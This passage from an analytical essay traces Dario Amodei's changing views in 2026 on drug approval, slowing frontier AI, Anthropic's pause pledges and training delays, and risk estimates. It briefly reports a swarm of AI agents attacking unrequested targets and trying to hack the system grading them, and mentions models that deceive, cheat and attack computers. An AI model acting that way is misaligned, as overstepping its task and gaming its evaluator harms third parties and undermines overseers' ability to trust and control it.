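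Suppose regulators can assess 100 drug candidates a year and AI raises applications from 100 to 1,000 a year. After five years, 4,500 candidates would be waiting, which would take 45 years to assess. The tenfold increase in discoveries would bring patients no more drugs than before, although regulators could assess the most promising candidates first.

Even without a queue, seven or eight years is too slow for his 2024 forecasts, in which he allowed 5 to 10 years for nearly all the cures and about one year to test a really effective drug. At the typical pace, no drug discovered during a five-year compressed century would reach patients before it ended, and if the century took ten years, only drugs from the first two or three would.

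Amodei wants regulators to set the conditions now for accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests, and to let trials enroll fewer participants by using simulated or existing data. He also wants them to develop early biological measurements that can stand in for long-term results, especially for aging and brain diseases. These measurements would matter most for his forecast of a doubled lifespan, which would take the longest to test. All of these reforms depend partly on progress in AI safety, because a regulator who accepts a model's prediction instead of an animal test has to trust the model.

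In 2024 Amodei claimed that risks are the only thing standing between humanity and a very good future. Slow drug approval is an exception, because it is neither misalignment nor misuse. He had already complained about needless bureaucracy in 2024, but only as one of several limits on speed. In June he treats it as a problem that governments must solve as soon as possible, and he also worries that the economy could get stuck with very fast growth and extreme inequality. In effect he has amended the 2024 claim without withdrawing it. Slow approval only causes delay, so he can still hold the narrower claim that misalignment and misuse are the only permanent obstacles.

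Delay can still do a lot of harm. By the rule worked out for early 2026, a one-year delay in all of AI's benefits is about as bad for people alive today as 0.6 percentage points of extra risk. Cutting five years from drug approval could therefore do as much good as reducing risk by up to 3 points, which is as much as many safety projects could hope to achieve. The leverage argument may still favor work on risks, because drug companies already have strong reasons to press for faster approval. Anthropic published detailed proposals on model testing and job losses alongside the essay and promised substantial money for them, but it made no such promise about drugs.

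### The call to slow down

Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down, if that ever became necessary. Amodei was one of them. By September 12 he thought a slowdown had become necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models.

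He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

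His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so the evaluators can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he still wants to deny China advanced chips and stop its companies from copying American models.

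Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers couldn't have done much with the time. He writes that studying the models of that period to learn how to control powerful AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time well.

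Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Amodei's rivals Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis soon supported the proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and a Chinese state newspaper called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

### What he had said about slowing in January

Eight months earlier, Amodei had written that the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and that if all the companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He saw using chip controls to give democracies time to be careful as the only way to achieve even a "slight moderation".

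The September plan is hard to describe as a slight moderation. In June Amodei thought powerful AI might need only another year or two of progress. If so, an extra year or two would double the wait. A defender could say that the plan is still the same idea, because it doesn't halt training, it keeps the restrictions on chips, and the year or two he asks for is no longer than the lead he hoped for in 2025.

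The plan also has a problem that Amodei himself identified in January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a later passage in which he says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of one or two years would use up that whole lead unless China slowed too. He could reply that tighter chip controls would lengthen the lead, but in January he complained that American policymakers had largely rejected such measures.

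Amodei did change his mind about slowing down. He says that over a few months he "became convinced" that preventing harm would take more than safety research. His view of what is necessary changed more clearly than his view of what is possible. He admits that some of the steps may be much harder than others, and he still thinks that nobody can stop AI altogether. In 2025 he had already named conditions under which he would argue for slowing down.

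There is much less evidence that he changed his probabilities. In June, Huxiu put his estimate of the chance that civilization collapses at 10 to 25 percent. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gave the same range in October, but both may have repeated his 2023 figure. The two reasons he gave in September are bad news, so he presumably thought continuing at full speed had become riskier. If he also thought a slowdown had become more likely, his overall estimate could have stayed the same.

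In February 2026, seven months before it asked the whole industry to slow down, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported at the time that the company was easing its restrictions to avoid slowing down. The change fits what Amodei had written in January, since a company that expects its rivals to carry on gains little by stopping alone. It fits less well with the September request, because if an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, the pledge was worth keeping.

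### What a slower pace does to the cures

In the September essay, Amodei says he believes AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", which means between 2031 and 2036. In his 2024 forecast, he counted the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI. If it arrives in 2027 or 2028, as he suggested in June, the cures would come between 2032 and 2038, and his slowdown would move them to between 2033 and 2040. The dates don't strictly conflict, because he says only that AI "could" do this, but he has not allowed for the delay he is asking for.

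Some people would die because of the delay. Amodei mentions his father's death again, and reveals that he survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. At current rates, about 124 million people would die during a two-year delay, though AI could not have saved all of them. For people alive today, such a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 1.2 percentage points. Someone who starts from 25 percent and expects the risk to fall "greatly" must expect a much larger reduction than that. Halving the risk would lower it by 12.5 points, about ten times the reduction needed to justify the delay.

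His two proposals also complement each other, because governments could use the extra time to speed up drug approval. If powerful AI arrives at the start of 2028 and immediately discovers a cure, but approval takes seven and a half years, patients get the drug in mid-2035. If AI arrives two years later, but governments have by then cut approval to four years, patients get it at the start of 2034. The slower plan would deliver the first cures sooner and more safely, but it needs two difficult political reforms to succeed at about the same time.

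Amodei's hope for the cures is therefore compatible with his call for a slowdown. That hope would be harder to reconcile with a ban on powerful AI, which he has never supported.

### November: "very small" risks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a "fixed, random probability of disaster". In his view, the right choices can make the risk "very small", though never zero.

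This sounds more hopeful than 25 percent, but like "our odds are good" in January, it depends on what people do. Suppose the risk is 2 percent if people choose well and 40 percent if they don't. An overall risk of 25 percent then implies only about a 40 percent chance that they will choose well. Read this way, his figure is mainly a forecast of human behavior, and "very small" describes the risk if people choose well. This also explains how he can dislike the term p(doom) and still give a number when asked.

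Amodei may be wrong about how small the risk can get. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his view without arguing for it. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei has to believe it, since nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the front while setting a good example. The criticism is fair. Good safeguards work for most problems with current models, as Mowshowitz concedes, but this is weak evidence about systems smarter than the people supervising them.

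Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, not one or two. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. Amodei still calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be safe. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to think otherwise, "we would stop".

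That promise is much weaker than the one the company dropped in February. The old promise applied whenever safeguards were inadequate for a particular model, whereas the new one applies only if Anthropic concludes that safe AI is impossible. Anthropic has given no test for deciding that.

Anthropic took more concrete steps in November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading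 companies to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first.

Lifland used his group's forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it kept to this throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

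He estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the rest of Anthropic's research carries on. These are median estimates from a very uncertain model. Even so, Anthropic's voluntary steps gain about a month at most, whereas Amodei wanted a year or two. If the delay keeps growing in proportion to the wait, a law would have to impose a wait of around seven months to gain a year. Amodei's draft would let a government agency lengthen the initial period substantially, so the law could in principle impose a wait that long.

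The November delay is still some evidence of what he believes. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic accepted the delay without any promise from its rivals. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work. That could matter more than the delay if the researchers stay in safety work.

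### Whether hope and alarm are marketing

Critics have long suspected that Amodei's warnings serve his business. In 2025 an interviewer said Jensen Huang had accused him of wanting to control the industry, which Amodei angrily denied. The January essay drew a milder version of the charge. Quartz wrote that it also read as "a positioning statement", and Kahn recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. In September, Alberto reported that some readers saw the call for a slowdown as a ploy to promote Anthropic before it sold shares, though he chose to take Amodei's worries at face value.

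Anthropic's filing for the sale, on October 26, expressed the same hope and alarm. The founders told investors that AI could bring great advances in curing diseases, and the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in a SpaceX filing. Anthropic presented the sale as a way to reduce the dangers of AI. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton business school says the company is asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

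The filing is a poor test of sincerity. A company can be sued for hiding a danger from investors if that danger materializes, but it rarely gets into trouble for listing too many, so its lawyers would want the warnings whether or not anyone there believed them. The filing does show that Anthropic was willing to tell investors what Amodei had been telling everyone else. Channel 4 News' *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* reports that investors "piled in anyway".

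The harshest version of the charge appeared after the shares began trading. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's October filing had already described the delay announced on November 30 as a risk to the business. Five weeks after the filing, Amodei presented the delay as leadership on safety. The shares rose about 7 percent that morning, though index funds also had to buy them that day. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule, so nobody could check how long the delay was.

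In June, Amodei answered the general charge while responding to people in the AI industry who said that AI needed "better marketing", by which they meant more cheerful executives. Clearly, not all of his rivals think that alarm is good for sales. Amodei rejected the call for better marketing "completely" and wrote that people worry about AI because its risks are real, so public concern is democratic accountability working as it should. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an interview the day after the September essay, he accused the industry of having lied about the risks for too long.

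*Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir "céder le libre arbitre humain"* (Tahiti Infos, 2026) reports that Altman said in November that offering people a cure for cancer would be a terrible sales pitch if they had to live like pampered Labradors, with machines deciding their future. He and other executives were attacking what they saw as Anthropic's readiness to hand control to AI. Amodei called the idea absurd and said people should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or safety.

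Amodei himself offers evidence that supports both sides. In the January essay, he says that many people advised Anthropic to stop advocating AI regulation and export controls, but that its valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it had been doing so. He means that a company can be candid without hurting its business, but a cynic could just as well conclude that candor is profitable.

The marketing theory is also difficult to test because it can explain anything he does. Under this theory, promises of cures sell the product, warnings advertise its power, regulation burdens smaller competitors, and a delay makes the company look responsible. Because the theory fits all of these, none of them is good evidence for it. Decisions that cost Anthropic money are a better test. In February, according to Nolan, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology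 after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic also held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei later said the company probably lost a significant part of its lead as a result. These decisions don't prove he is sincere, but a company that cared only about sales would have had good reasons to decide differently.

Even a proven sales motive would not make his statements inconsistent. A surgeon who is paid to operate can still give the patient the correct odds, and an honest person can hold contradictory beliefs. Whether a 25 percent chance of disaster is consistent with a forecast that diseases will be cured depends on what the two claims mean, not on who profits from them.

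Nobody can check Amodei's catastrophe figure, so readers should give it less weight if he gains from a particular answer. The figure gets some support from people with less influence over Anthropic's message, who give similar numbers. In September one of the company's leading researchers put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Employees may also have a financial interest, though, because they can own shares. Amodei's motive matters less for the length of the November delay, which outsiders could verify. He says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could compare the original training schedule with what the company did and publish the result.
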